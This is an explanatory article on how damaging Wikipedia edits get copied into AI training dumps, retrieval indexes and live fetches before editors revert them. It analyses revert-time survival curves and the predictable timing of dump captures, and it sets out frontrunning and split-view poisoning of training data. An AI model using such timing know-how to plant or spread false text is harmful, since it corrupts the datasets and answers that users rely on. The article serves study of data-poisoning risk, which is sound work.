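# Timing edits to wiki snapshots: how long planted text must survive to enter AI datasets and search indexes

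## How a wiki edit reaches AI datasets and search indexes

A wiki is a website that readers can edit. On Wikipedia, the best-known wiki, almost anyone can change almost any article, and on most articles the change goes live as soon as the editor saves it. Some edits damage articles by adding insults, jokes, wrong dates or false reports that somebody has died. Volunteers and automatic programs undo most of this damage quickly, often within minutes, and people who read Wikipedia in a browser usually no longer see it after that.

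AI developers mostly work from copies of Wikipedia, which they use to train language models (the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large collections of text) and to build search indexes so that a chatbot can look things up. A copy made while an article was damaged still contains the damage after the article is repaired. Whether a copy includes the damage depends on how long the damage stays live and when somebody copies the page.

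### Revisions, reverts and the people who make them

Wikipedia runs on MediaWiki, a free software package that saves each edit as a new revision of the page and keeps the earlier versions. According to comments in a copy of the MediaWiki source code hosted by DragonFly BSD, an operating-system project, each revision record contains a unique number, keys to the page, the edit comment and the editor, a timestamp, and a reference to the stored text. Visitors to an article see the newest revision. Older revisions are listed under the "View history" tab, each with its own permanent address.

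According to Wikipedia's *Help:Reverting* page, a revert is an edit that undoes an earlier edit, and it can be made in several ways. An editor can open an old revision and save it again, which the software tags as a manual revert. The "undo" link removes one edit and keeps everything after it, provided the later edits don't overlap with the bad one. Rollback is quicker because an administrator or another editor with rollback rights can cancel all of the latest consecutive edits by the same person with one click and no preview.

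None of these deletes anything. A revert adds a new revision, usually with the same text as the last good one, and the damaged revision stays in the page history. A special form of rollback for floods of vandalism hides both the bad edits and their reverts from the public list of recent changes, but those edits too "remain in the database", according to Wikipedia's help page on reverting. Administrators can separately hide a revision from the public, for example to protect a private address, but this happens much less often than a revert. Because the damage and its repair both carry timestamps, researchers can subtract one from the other to get the time to revert.

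Bots, which are programs that edit automatically, find vandalism fastest. Two volunteers built the best-known one, ClueBot NG, in 2010. It uses machine learning to judge whether a new edit is vandalism. Volunteer patrollers come next, checking the list of recent changes for damage. Any registered user can also put an article on a personal watchlist to monitor it. Finally, an ordinary reader may notice the damage and fix it.

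These finders probably catch different things. A statistical classifier can flag a burst of obscenities, but it takes someone who knows the subject or checks the source to notice a plausible wrong date. In May 2005 a user added false and defamatory statements to the biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler, and they stayed up until September, when a friend of his came across them. Wikipedia has added defences since then. Filters block some edits before they go live, and administrators can restrict the most-attacked articles to established users. Damaging edits that get past these defences stay live for anything from seconds to months.

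### Three ways out of the wiki

Text leaves a wiki by three main routes, and they differ in who decides when the copying happens.

The official route is through dumps, which are bulk files of a wiki's pages published by its operator. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that operates Wikipedia, publishes them on a regular schedule. The dump that most people want for its text contains only the newest revision of each article at the time the export program reaches that page. Damage that is added and removed between two dumps therefore doesn't appear in the file, but damage that is live when the program reaches the page is included, with nothing to distinguish it from the rest of the article.

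Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, argue that dumps are the route that matters for AI training because, they say, Wikipedia forbids crawling, in which an outside program fetches and stores live web pages. Yet in slides on bot traffic, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that bandwidth use had risen 50% since January 2024, mainly because of bots, and that crawlers request any address on its servers, including the bug tracker and the code-review site. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, link the growing demand especially to the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons, the projects' shared media library. Because images and videos use far more bandwidth than text, the 50% rise is a poor measure of how often a crawler copies any particular article.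 It does show that outsiders copy from the live site on a large scale, at times of their own choosing.

OpenAI runs one crawler, GPTBot, to gather training material and another, OAI-SearchBot, for search results. A site's owner can allow one and block the other, but if the owner allows both, OpenAI may use the results of a single crawl for both purposes. One visit before an editor repairs a damaged paragraph could then put that paragraph into both a training set and a search index.

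The third route is the live fetch, in which a search tool or an AI agent (a program that works through a task in many steps) requests a page when it needs it. Akamai, a company that carries web traffic for other firms' sites, identifies a separate OpenAI fetcher, ChatGPT-User, that retrieves pages in real time when a user or a connected application asks for fresh information. The person asking the question unknowingly sets the time of the fetch. If the article is damaged at that moment, even very briefly, the answer may repeat the damage. The exposure mostly ends once the damage is reverted, unless the tool keeps the page in a cache or the agent saves what it read to a lasting memory.

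All three are captures: moments at which some system copies a given page. What differs is what becomes of the copy.

### What developers build from the copies

Training sets are the older use. Carlini and colleagues report that English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an influential early language model from Google, and all of WikiText, a standard collection for language modelling. They put its share of the Pile, a much larger and more mixed collection, at 1.5%. Training sets in other languages tend to rely more on Wikipedia because less other text is available. The multilingual version of BERT, for example, was trained entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages.

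People also reuse these datasets for years. When the paper came out, WikiQA, a set of questions with answers from Wikipedia, had more than 30,000 downloads, and WikiBio, which is used to train programs to write biographies, had more than 19,000. If a damaged sentence got into the text used to build such a dataset, every downloaded copy contains it, and later repairs to the article don't remove it.

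Planted text that enters a dataset may not change the model trained on it. Developers filter and deduplicate their text, and one altered sentence among billions may well have no detectable effect. Carlini and colleagues deliberately leave the question of effect to a large earlier literature, in which some attacks worked with control over as little as 0.001% of an uncurated training set. They ask whether an outsider could get chosen text into the dataset at all, which is a necessary step towards harm.

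A retrieval index is a searchable store of text passages that a chatbot draws on while answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages. It starts with outside sources. A program takes in their content, splits it into short chunks, and computes an embedding for each chunk, which is a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. When a user asks a question, the system finds the chunks that best match it and ranks them. It then adds the top-ranked chunks to the text the model will see, the model writes an answer, and the system delivers it.

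The second stage matters most for a damaged wiki page. Once a program has split the page into chunks and indexed them, later answers draw on those chunks, not the live article, until someone indexes the page again. A single damaged chunk can therefore appear in answers to many people over many days. The effect is also more direct than in training, where a sentence is one among billions, because retrieval can give the model that exact sentence as evidence for its answer.

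Researchers have studied how to attack this stage far more than how to protect it. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues collected, 42 mainly concern planting bad content before retrieval. Of 56 papers on defence, only four mainly concern the integrity, origin and repair of the stored content. Companies may well do more than they publish, but the imbalance is still odd, because a revert would have to take effect at this stage to help.

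### One edit, from noon onwards

Suppose the current revision of a small town's Wikipedia article, revision A, includes the sentence "The bandstand has a green roof." At noon, somebody changes "green" to "purple" for fun.

| Time | Event | Roof in the live article | Roof in the search index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:59 | Revision A is current | green | green, from an earlier crawl |
| 12:00 | The joker saves revision B | purple | green |
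| 12:04 | A crawler copies the page for the index | purple | purple |
| 12:06 | A patroller reverts, which creates revision C | green | purple |
| Three weeks later | A tourist asks a chatbot about the bandstand | green | purple |

Wikipedia corrected the wrong colour in six minutes, which is quick for an obscure article, and anyone who looks at the page at 12:07 sees no error. The tourist still gets the wrong answer three weeks later because the chatbot takes it from the copy made at 12:04. A revert changes only the live page, so copies that other people already hold stay the same unless those people fetch the page again.

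The purple roof text stays in a search index until the next crawl of the page, provided the index then replaces the old chunk. In a training set published as a fixed file, it lasts as long as people use the file.

Even before chatbots, false or private information could remain on other sites after Wikipedia removed it. When Seigenthaler got his biography corrected in 2005, the false statements stayed for about three more weeks on Reference.com and Answers.com, which took their text from Wikipedia. In September 2018, somebody on the network of the US House of Representatives added the home addresses and phone numbers of three senators to their articles. Wikipedia soon reverted the edits and hid those revisions from public view, but an automated feed had already reposted the information elsewhere.

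### Two clocks

In the bandstand case, the time from the edit at noon to its revert, R, is six minutes, and the time from the edit to the next capture, C, is four minutes. The captured copy contains the damage whenever C is smaller than R. If the crawler had come at 12:07, with everything else the same, its copy would not have contained the joke.

Carlini and colleagues state the same condition from the perspective of whoever takes the snapshot. If it takes time Δ to detect and revert a bad edit, the snapshot will include any bad edit made less than Δ before capture.

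Whether damage enters a copy depends on both when it is reverted and when the page is captured. Even if a bot removes the damage after thirty seconds, a capture within those thirty seconds will include it. A dump that next runs in a week will miss damage that stands for only three days, although a crawler or a live fetch may well pick it up in the meantime. Each system that copies the page has its own capture time, so the damage stays out of every copy only if the revert comes before all of them.

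Vandalism made at an arbitrary time is unlikely to land in any one dump, because dumps are days or weeks apart and most vandalism lasts minutes. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider it unlikely to affect a dataset. They worry more about what they call frontrunning, which is making an edit shortly before a capture so that the page is copied before anyone reverts the edit. The editor cannot do much to lengthen the time to reversion (R), but can make the time to capture (C) very short if the moment of capture is predictable.

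The same paper introduces a second attack, split-view poisoning, which is easy to confuse with frontrunning. It targets datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses. After the dataset's makers have checked an address, the attacker changes what it serves, for instance by buying an expired domain name, so later downloaders receive something the makers never saw. In frontrunning, by contrast, the attacker needs only a few minutes of access to someone else's page, and everyone who downloads the resulting snapshot gets the same damaged text.

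## How long damaging edits stay live

The page history makes it easy to work out the time to revert, R, for a single edit. Summarising R over millions of edits is harder, because some damage lasts ten seconds and some lasts months.

A survival curve, S(t), shows the share of damaging edits still live t minutes or hours after they were saved. It starts at 100%, can only fall, and reaches 50% at the median time to revert. If a crawler copied a thousand articles, each exactly ten minutes after it was damaged, the share of copies containing the damage would be S(10 minutes).

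### Half within five minutes

Carlini and colleagues measured revert times on English Wikipedia to find out how long an attacker's text would stay live. They collected every edit from January 2021 to June 2022 and searched editors' comments on their changes for strings that usually mark a revert, such as "rv". They assumed that each revert undid the edit immediately before it and measured the time between the two.

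| Time since the edit | Share already reverted | Share still live, S(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 50% | about 50% |
| 30 minutes | about 65% | about 35% |
| 1 hour | about 68% | about 32% |
| 1 day | about 90% | about 10% |

Every edit behind these figures is one that somebody did eventually revert, which matters a good deal further on.

Editors remove damaging edits quickly at first, then much more slowly. They remove half within five minutes, but an edit that survives the first half hour has roughly a 91% chance of surviving the next half hour. An edit that has lasted an hour has about a 31% chance of lasting the day.

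If every edit had the same chance of removal in each minute, and half were removed within five minutes, a quarter would remain after ten minutes and one in 4,096 after an hour. The measured share remaining after an hour is nearly one in three. A mixture of easy and hard cases would produce this pattern even if age itself didn't protect an edit. Bots and patrollers quickly remove what they recognise, and the rest stays until somebody else notices it.

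### Why the average misleads

Revert times have a long tail, so a few very slow repairs largely determine the mean but barely affect the median. Suppose editors revert five bad edits after 1 minute, 2 minutes, 4 minutes, 9 minutes and 30 days. The median is 4 minutes and the mean is about six days. If the slowest revert had taken 60 days, the mean would be about twelve days and the median would still be 4 minutes.

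Carlini and colleagues give two different averages in the same paper for how long vandalism stays on Wikipedia. They first write, citing a Wikipedia page, that editors revert it "in a few minutes on average". Later, when proposing defences, they give an average of 2.5 hours from their own data. "A few minutes" fairly describes the median, but not the mean.

Even 2.5 hours is too low for the published curve. The mean time to revert equals the area under S(t), and because the curve never rises, the four points in the table set a minimum for that area. At least 50% of the edits were live for the whole of the first five minutes, at least 35% until the half hour, at least 32% until the hour, and at least 10% until the end of the day:

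0.50 × 5/60 + 0.35 × 25/60 + 0.32 × 30/60 + 0.10 × 23 ≈ 2.65 hours

The slowest tenth of the edits account for 2.4 of those hours. The sum is the lowest the table allows, because it assumes that editors removed each edit as early as possible and that any edit still live after a day disappeared as the day ended. A smooth curve through the same points gives a mean of about four hours, even if every edit that outlasted the day is counted as lasting exactly one day.

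Rounding could bring the minimum down to about 2.5 hours, but only if those favourable assumptions were true. It seems more likely that the calculation left out the longest waits. On the same smooth curve, the mean for edits reverted within a day is a little under two hours, so a cut-off some way past one day could produce a figure of 2.5, although Carlini and colleagues describe no such cut-off. Either way, the points on the curve are a better guide than the average. About a quarter of the edits would still be live after 2.5 hours.

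### How researchers recognise a revert

MediaWiki stores revisions, and researchers have to work out which ones are reverts. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) distinguishes identity reverts, which return a page to an exact earlier state, from partial reverts, which remove part of an edit, and declarative reverts, which the editor announces in a comment.

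Identity reverts are the easiest to find automatically. A program computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each revision's text and checks whether an earlier revision of the same page has the same hash. This works in any language and doesn't depend on editors' comments, but it only finds reverts that return the whole page to an earlier state.

*Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia* (DeDeo, 2014) gives an example of a revert that a search for identical page text would miss. One editor adds the story of George Washington and the cherry tree to an article, another adds a sentence about political parties, and a third deletes the cherry tree story. The third editor has undone the first one's work, but the resulting page matches no earlier version because it still contains the sentence about political parties.

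DeDeo found 14,976 reverts in the article on George W. Bush by searching for identical text. Including edits that exactly reversed some earlier change raised the total by about 7%, to 15,982, and a sentence-by-sentence comparison raised it to 16,021. One of the additional cases was a paragraph that stayed up from 18 to 29 May 2009 while other people edited the page around it.

Seven percent is a small share, but the missing cases are probably weighted towards slow repairs. If an editor removes damage at once, nobody has had time to change anything else, so the page returns to exactly its old text. After eleven days on a busy page, it almost never does. Searching for identical text therefore probably undercounts damage that stays live for a long time. On the other hand, DeDeo cautions that not every one of these cases is a repair, since an editor may delete a sentence simply because they think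 a later addition has made it unnecessary.

Carlini and colleagues' search through comments has different gaps. Bots and revert tools usually leave a standard comment that is easy to match, but the search misses a wrong date corrected by hand with the comment "fixed" or no comment at all. Carlini and colleagues expect their word lists to be imperfect because none of them actively contributes to Wikipedia in any language. They say that in languages other than English they caught only some of the reverts, often automated ones. Automated reverts are presumably faster, so this too would make damage look more short-lived than it is.

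A comment also doesn't show which edit the editor was undoing. Suppose a vandal changes an article at 12:00, 12:10 and 12:20, and a patroller removes all three changes at 12:25. If the researcher pairs the revert with the edit just before it, the time to revert is five minutes, but the page was damaged for 25 minutes and a crawler could have copied the damage at any point in that time. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption makes the times too short in such cases. Geiger and Halfaker found reverts by matching identical text, but they also kept only the last edit that each revert removed, so their times have the same bias.

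According to Geiger and Halfaker, an earlier review found the different definitions "fairly consistent with each other" in how well they predicted disputes between human editors. Two methods can identify the same disputed pages and still give different estimates of how long the damage lasted.

Wikipedia's software also tags edits that are later reverted. Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026), in *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*, used these tags but found that they don't show when the revert happened or who made it. To get both, they searched each page's history for a later revision that restored an earlier version or used the undo function. They found the reverting revision for 98.6% of 16,381 tagged article edits. Most of the others were on pages that administrators had since deleted. A study of reverts may also miss invented articles, however long they stood, because administrators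 can delete an article outright without anyone reverting it.

Wikimedia's *Analytics Datasets* also include a monthly history of every revision since 2001, with reverted and reverting edits already marked. Wikimedia rebuilds the whole file each month because a revert made today can change the record of an edit made ten years ago. An edit listed as surviving in one month's file may therefore be listed as reverted in the next. Each file slightly undercounts bad edits among recent revisions, because editors have had less time to find them.

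### Damage that nobody has found

Comments, tags and matching text reveal damage only if somebody noticed it. A false date still in an article today has not been reverted, so the edit looks like any other. The published curve leaves it out, even though it has lasted longer than most of the edits the curve includes.

The size of the effect depends on the share of damaging edits that nobody ever finds. Call it u. If S_found(t) is the curve for the damage that people do find, the curve for all damage is

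S(t) = u + (1 − u) × S_found(t)

Nobody knows u, so the values below are only illustrations, applied to the English Wikipedia figures.

| Share never found, u | Live after 5 minutes | Live after 1 hour | Live after 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 32% | 10% |
| 10% | 55% | 39% | 19% |
| 20% | 60% | 46% | 28% |

If one damaging edit in ten is never noticed, the share still live after five minutes rises only from 50% to 55%, but the share live after a day nearly doubles. The survival curve then levels off at 10% instead of falling towards zero, so the mean survival time is infinite. Missing these edits therefore has little effect on published figures for the first few minutes but makes figures for a day or a week unreliable.

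Medical researchers have a similar difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They include those patients in the calculation as having lived at least, say, five years, which statisticians call censoring. This requires knowing who the patients are, and nobody has a list of the damaging edits still live on a wiki, so those edits can't be included in the same way.

Planting errors deliberately and timing the repairs would avoid this problem, since the experimenter would know about every error, including the ones nobody caught. Carlini and colleagues say this would be the most accurate method, but they rejected it as unethical and edited nothing. Specialists could instead check a random sample of edits that are still live against sources. That would damage nothing, but it would be slow, and the checkers would probably miss some of the same plausible errors that everyone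 else had missed.

### Newcomers, bots and a bot that stopped working

Zhou and colleagues studied whether new editors on English Wikipedia keep editing after a volunteer mentor answers their first question. They followed 34,073 newcomers who asked their first question between 2021 and 2026. To judge the quality of the newcomers' edits, they had to work out who had reverted what, and when.

When other editors reverted a newcomer's article edit, they did so after a median of 105 minutes, about twenty times the median in the data from Carlini and colleagues. When newcomers reverted their own edits, the median was one minute, and 83% of those reverts came within ten minutes. Typically, a newcomer breaks an article's formatting, notices and undoes the change.

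The difference between five minutes and 105 probably has more to do with who made the edits than with when they were made. Someone who writes to a mentor, usually with a question about editing, is unlikely to be a vandal. Their bad edits are more likely to be clumsy or unsourced than obscene, and a bot built to recognise vandalism would leave most of those for a human. The search through comments covers every kind of editor, including people who type insults into articles, and is more likely to pick up the automated reverts that remove such edits.

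Even the 105-minute median is on the low side, because Zhou and colleagues counted only reverts made within 48 hours, and adding later ones could only raise it. They found 12,666 reverts in that window, 1,375 of them by the newcomers themselves. The tags had marked 16,381 edits, so more than a fifth of these must have been reverted later or have no known revert time. A researcher who counted every revert would include the self-reverts, which would lower the median.

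Reverts between bots are an extreme case of slow reverts. Geiger and Halfaker collected 924,945 of them, made between 2001 and 2016 on seven language versions of Wikipedia. For articles, the median time to revert was 62 days. On English Wikipedia, the median was 138 days and the mean was 355. The English median rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 in 2016.

Of the bot reverts on articles, 95.8% were routine work on links and redirects, not repairs, so their timing doesn't show that some damage on Wikipedia stands for most of a year. In March 2013, for example, a program called Addbot undid 146,614 changes that other bots had made to English Wikipedia. The changes were links to the same article in other languages. Wikipedia had moved those links to a central database, so Addbot removed the redundant copies from the articles with the community's approval.

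A few such cases can badly skew a dataset's average. One wait of 138 days adds as much to the total as nearly 40,000 five-minute repairs. The risk depends on how reverts are detected. Searching for identical text picks up this sort of housekeeping, because removing a link often returns the page to an earlier state. Searching edit comments probably misses most of it, because a bot that tidies links is unlikely to write "revert".

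Bots also affect the overall speed of reverts. In the first half of 2011, one of Wikipedia's most prolific anti-vandalism bots broke down four times, for days or weeks at a stretch. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) treated the breakdowns as natural experiments and found that the overall time to revert almost doubled while the bot was down. Other editors and programs initially reverted a smaller share of the edits made in those periods, but they eventually reverted the ones that had been missed.

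More damage was live at any given moment during the breakdowns, which mattered to anyone copying Wikipedia then but made little difference to someone reading the article a year later. The survival curve therefore depends on which programs are running and how many patrollers are at work. The 2011 figures are too old to show how much English Wikipedia relies on any one bot today, and the curve for 2021 and 2022 describes only those 18 months and the tools editors had then.

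### Obvious vandalism and plausible falsehood

Damage that anyone can see is repaired fastest. In 2004, Viégas and colleagues studied mass deletions, in which someone wipes out all or nearly all of an article. *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, 2007) reports that the 2004 study found a median repair time of 2.8 minutes. This was years before today's anti-vandalism bots, and the repairs took no knowledge of the subject because an empty page is obviously wrong.

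The false statements about John Seigenthaler, which read like ordinary biography, lasted about four months. That is roughly 60,000 times as long as 2.8 minutes, which shows how much survival times can differ between the two kinds of damage. But a single case can't establish a typical survival time for plausible falsehoods, and this one is famous partly because it lasted so long.

Priedhorsky and colleagues counted how many times people viewed an article while it was damaged, because they thought duration was the wrong measure. The old traffic logs no longer existed, so they estimated the views. They took each article's views in a month of 2007, scaled them down because Wikipedia had fewer visitors in earlier years, and scaled them up because fewer articles had shared those visitors. By this method, an article with 1,000 views a day in 2007 would have had about 298 a day in June 2004, and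 six days of damage at that time would have reached nearly 1,800 views. They concluded that the chance of meeting damage in a typical view was small but growing. Volunteers and bots repaired 42% of vandalism within a single view and 70% within ten.

Views are a sensible measure of harm to readers, but they can mislead about how likely an error is to be copied. An error that stands for three weeks on a page with one view a day gets 21 views. One that stands for five minutes on a page with 10,000 views a day gets about 35, so it does more harm by this measure. But a dump copies each article once, whether or not anyone reads it, and the first error is live for about 6,000 times as long, so it is much more likely to be copied. Views are a better guide for live fetches, which follow the questions people ask.

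How long a damaging edit lasts also depends on how closely editors watch the page. DeDeo examined 62 heavily edited articles, including those on Barack Obama and the Second World War, and found that more than 80% of the time the next revert came within a day of the last one. This measures the time between reverts, not how long damage stayed live, but it does mean that somebody was nearly always checking those pages. An article about a village or a minor official may go months without being checked. Having many readers doesn't necessarily help, since Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people view an article and how often they edit it.

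The English Wikipedia survival curve is hard to apply to deliberate poisoning. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker might prefer quiet articles or languages with few moderators, and might make changes that look valid to a human reviewer. The curve averages over every article, and most of the reverts behind it are of damage that a bot or patroller recognised, so a careful falsehood on a neglected page would probably outlast most of the edits it covers. An attacker who planted many such edits at once would be more conspicuous, because editors can check a suspicious account's other edits. The survival curve for a bulk attack may therefore be closer to that of ordinary vandalism.

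## When a page is copied, and how predictable that is

Wikipedia's dumps don't record when the export program read each article. People tend to use the date in the file name instead, which can be wrong by most of a day.

### The date, the start and the reading of a page

The date in a dump's name labels the whole run, but the program needs hours to work through a large wiki. It may read one article within minutes of starting and another late in the evening, and each article's copy depends only on when the program reads it.

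Suppose a run dated 1 June starts at 01:00 and reaches the article with the bandstand at 19:30. If a prankster edits the article at 19:20 to say the roof is purple, and a patroller reverts the edit at 19:35, the dump will include the false text, even though the edit was made more than eighteen hours after the run started and was reverted before anyone could download the file.

### How English Wikipedia's dumps ran in 2022

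When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, Wikimedia copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. The export program sorted the articles by page ID, the permanent number MediaWiki gives each page, and split the list into blocks. Separate workers read the blocks in parallel, each going from the lowest ID to the highest, and the copy took nearly a day.

A made-up wiki of 2,000 pages shows how this affects the file's contents. Two workers start at midnight, and each reads 1,000 pages in 20 hours. Somebody edits each of the pages below at 10:00.

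| Page number | Worker | Time of capture | Is the 10:00 edit in the dump? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 00:00 | no |
| 600 | first | 12:00 | yes |
| 1,000 | first | 20:00 | yes |
| 1,001 | second | 00:00 | no |
| 1,600 | second | 12:00 | yes |
| 2,000 | second | 20:00 | yes |

Plotted against page number, capture time climbs from page 1 to page 1,000, drops back to midnight at page 1,001 and climbs again. Carlini and colleagues found the same sawtooth when they plotted real edits made around the run of 1 June 2022. The dump included only the edits below the line, which was almost perfectly straight within each worker's block.

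A dump made this way doesn't show Wikipedia as it stood at any one moment. If an editor of the made-up wiki moves a paragraph from page 1,000 to page 1,001 at 10:00, the dump won't contain the paragraph. The first worker read page 1,000 after the paragraph had gone, and the second worker read page 1,001 before it arrived. If the editor moves it the other way, the dump contains it twice.

### Why outsiders could predict a page's turn

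Capture times were predictable because the workers copied articles in the same order on every run and at nearly the same pace. An article that was copied nine hours into one run was copied roughly nine hours into the next. Wikimedia also published live statistics on each run, including when it started.

This predictability is reasonable for a public backup service. Reading pages in numerical order is simple, and people who depend on the files want to know when they will be ready. The predictability became a weakness only because it also helps someone time a bad edit to be live when the page is copied.

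Carlini and colleagues first reconstructed when past runs had read each page, so that they could find out how precise a prediction could be. The page history gives the time of every edit, so a page must have been captured between the last edit included in the dump and the first one left out. For a single article, those two edits are often several days apart. But each worker read its pages in order, so edits to neighbouring pages narrow the range of possible capture times considerably.

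They then estimated a capture time for each article and measured the distance from that estimate to the farther end of the gap. If the gap runs from 14:00 to 14:40 and the estimate is 14:15, the distance is 25 minutes. The average distance was 27 minutes. The average error was therefore at most 27 minutes, and it may have been much smaller because the true captures could have been closer to the estimates.

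Carlini and colleagues also used earlier runs to predict capture times in a later run. They checked the predictions against their own reconstruction of the later run, because nobody outside Wikimedia had the true times, and most were within roughly 30 minutes. To allow for errors in both the predictions and the reconstruction, they added the two error figures and assumed that an attacker could get within an hour of the true capture time on average. That seems cautious, because one of the figures is an upper bound and the two errors will sometimes cancel out.

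Predictions of when an article will be copied can be off by up to an hour, which is much less precise than the paper's claim that an attacker could predict the capture of any article "down to the minute". Editors revert half of damaging edits within five minutes, so an error of that size helps explain why the paper estimates successful captures for only 6.5% of articles.

According to the paper's main text, the predictions also tended to be too late, because they were based on the previous run and runs sped up slightly over time. A figure caption contradicts this, describing the predictions as generally too early. The main text is probably right, because a faster run reaches every page sooner than the last one did.

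Captures on smaller Wikipedias were generally easier to predict. If a whole run takes an hour, anyone who knows when it starts knows every page's capture time to within an hour. Smaller wikis also change less between runs, which keeps the pace steadier. Some of the larger ones, such as Spanish and Italian, were about as predictable as English. The method worked less well on wikis that people seldom edit, such as Slovak and Slovenian, because a long wait between edits leaves a wide gap in which the capture could have happened. This limits how precisely researchers can reconstruct capture times, but the captures themselves may have been just as regular.

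### What changed in January 2026

At a meeting on 12 January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation decided to publish files from a new export system next to the old ones and to run both systems once a month. The decision appears in *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikimedia's engineers plan and discuss their work.

The engineers stopped the mid-month run before announcing the change. One user asked why the run due on 20 January hadn't started, and another complained that the change had broken their workflows. A developer agreed that the team should have announced it first. The database tables that accompany the text, such as the lists of pages and categories, also went from twice a month to once, as a developer confirmed in Wikimedia Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem*.

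Wikimedia has deprecated some of the older text files, meaning it still publishes them but advises people to stop relying on them. It matters which files are deprecated because the old and new systems capture pages differently.

| File | Contents | System | Position after January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pages-articles | newest revision of articles, templates and a few other kinds of page | old | continues |
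| pages-meta-current | newest revision of every page, including talk pages | old | deprecated |
| pages-meta-history | every revision of every page | old | deprecated |
| content current | newest revision of every page | new | recommended |
| content history | every revision of every page | new | recommended |

The new system has no articles-only file. When a bot operator pointed this out on Wikimedia Phabricator, a developer replied that there was "no plan to remove" that file from the old system and that only the two larger files were deprecated.

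### Which system supplies AI developers

Most AI developers who use dumps probably still get their text from the old system. A 2024 copy of Wikipedia's database download page recommends the articles-only file as "probably what you want". That file leaves out talk and user pages and is a little over 19 GB compressed, whereas the full history runs to terabytes. Anyone who wants clean encyclopedia text for training or a search index has little reason to choose anything else. But the recommendation is meant for everyone who downloads Wikipedia, so it doesn't show which files AI companies download.

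The answer is firmer for existing datasets. Anything built from a standard text dump that Wikimedia published before 2026 came from the old system.

New datasets may gradually switch to the new export. the front page of the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads*, in a 2026 copy, labels the old text dumps as deprecated without mentioning the articles-only exception, and directs readers to the new export. A developer who follows that advice will download the new files and filter out the talk pages. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, Wikimedia eventually aims to turn off the old system's text export. That aim is hard to reconcile with keeping one of the old system's files indefinitely, so the exception may be temporary.

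The old system has also changed since 2022. A developer mentions in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* that by September 2025 the engineers had moved its jobs to Kubernetes, software that spreads work across a pool of machines, and had rewritten the scheduling. If its workers still read pages in numerical order at a steady pace, captures for the articles-only file are probably about as predictable as they were in 2022, but that is an inference. The error figures from Carlini and colleagues describe the old system and timetable, so they may be too high or too low for today's runs.

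### Does the new export have a single cut-off?

The new system reads internal tables to which Wikimedia has already copied the text, instead of working through the wiki page by page. One table holds every revision, and by February 2026 new edits were reaching it hourly, with a daily check for errors, according to a comment in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Get "edits hourly" on a daily basis*. Another holds only the newest revision of each page. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* describes it as updated daily and lists the file export among its uses.

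This puts an extra step between the live article and the file. Suppose the table's last update reflects the wiki as it stood at midnight, and the export writes the bandstand article to the file at 15:00. The old system would include the purple roof if the live article mentioned it at 15:00, but the new one would include it only if the article mentioned it at midnight. The page is captured when the table takes in its text, which may be hours before the export program starts.

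Wikimedia's engineers don't say in these discussions whether every page in a new file has the same cut-off. A trial run of the full-history export, reported on Wikimedia Phabricator in 2025, took just over 26 hours for English Wikipedia, more than three days for Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, and 36 seconds for the smallest wiki. If each page's cut-off were the moment the program wrote it to the file, English Wikipedia's cut-offs would be spread over slightly more time than in 2022.

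A single cut-off for each wiki seems more likely. The tables use Apache Iceberg, which lets a program read one fixed version of a table while other programs add data. If the export reads a wiki's table in a single read, every page comes from the same version and the sawtooth disappears. Cut-offs could still differ between wikis, because the engineers set exports of the large wikis to run one at a time, and the table may be updated before the later exports start.

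A shared cut-off wouldn't necessarily make captures harder to predict. In 2022 an outsider had to estimate a separate time for each article, with an error of perhaps half an hour or more. With a shared cut-off, an outsider would need to find only one time for the whole wiki, but that time would depend on internal updates, which outsiders may not be able to observe. The published discussions don't show which of these matters more, and neither do the 2022 measurements, because they describe a different process.

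The tables also bring a new kind of error, because they are copies and can miss edits. A program regularly compares the full table with Wikimedia's main databases and sends anything missing or mismatched to be added, according to an October 2024 status note on Wikimedia Phabricator. If the table misses a revert and the export runs before this check corrects it, the file could contain damage that an editor had already repaired on the live page.

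Lost reverts are probably rare. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update MediaWiki Content History SLO draft for SRE review*, a developer counted about 1.4 million revisions in the table for 28 August 2025 and 4,498 inconsistencies, or roughly three in a thousand. Very new wikis did much worse, and one had four revisions in the table for that day and 1,818 inconsistencies. Another engineer later objected that the inconsistency count was too high because some of the supposedly missing revisions had arrived by another path. A revised check in October found nothing missing from a day's edits on the German and Italian Wikipedias. So damage gets into a file far more often through an unlucky capture time than through a lost revert.

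### Crawlers, data services and live fetches

It is harder to predict when an outside crawler will copy a page. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose free archive of the web supplies text for many training sets, makes a new crawl roughly every month. Carlini and colleagues describe one that ran from 24 September to 8 October 2022 and collected 3.15 billion pages from 34 million registered domains. Someone who knew those dates in advance but not the order of visits could predict when a particular page would be copied only to within two weeks, compared with about an hour for a Wikipedia dump.

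The list of pages also changes between crawls. In that crawl, 1.3 billion addresses were new, and a crawl can leave out pages that an earlier one included. Carlini and colleagues noticed that domains seemed to get fewer visits after repeatedly failing to return a page, but they had deliberately set their own test domains to return errors, which may have affected what they saw.

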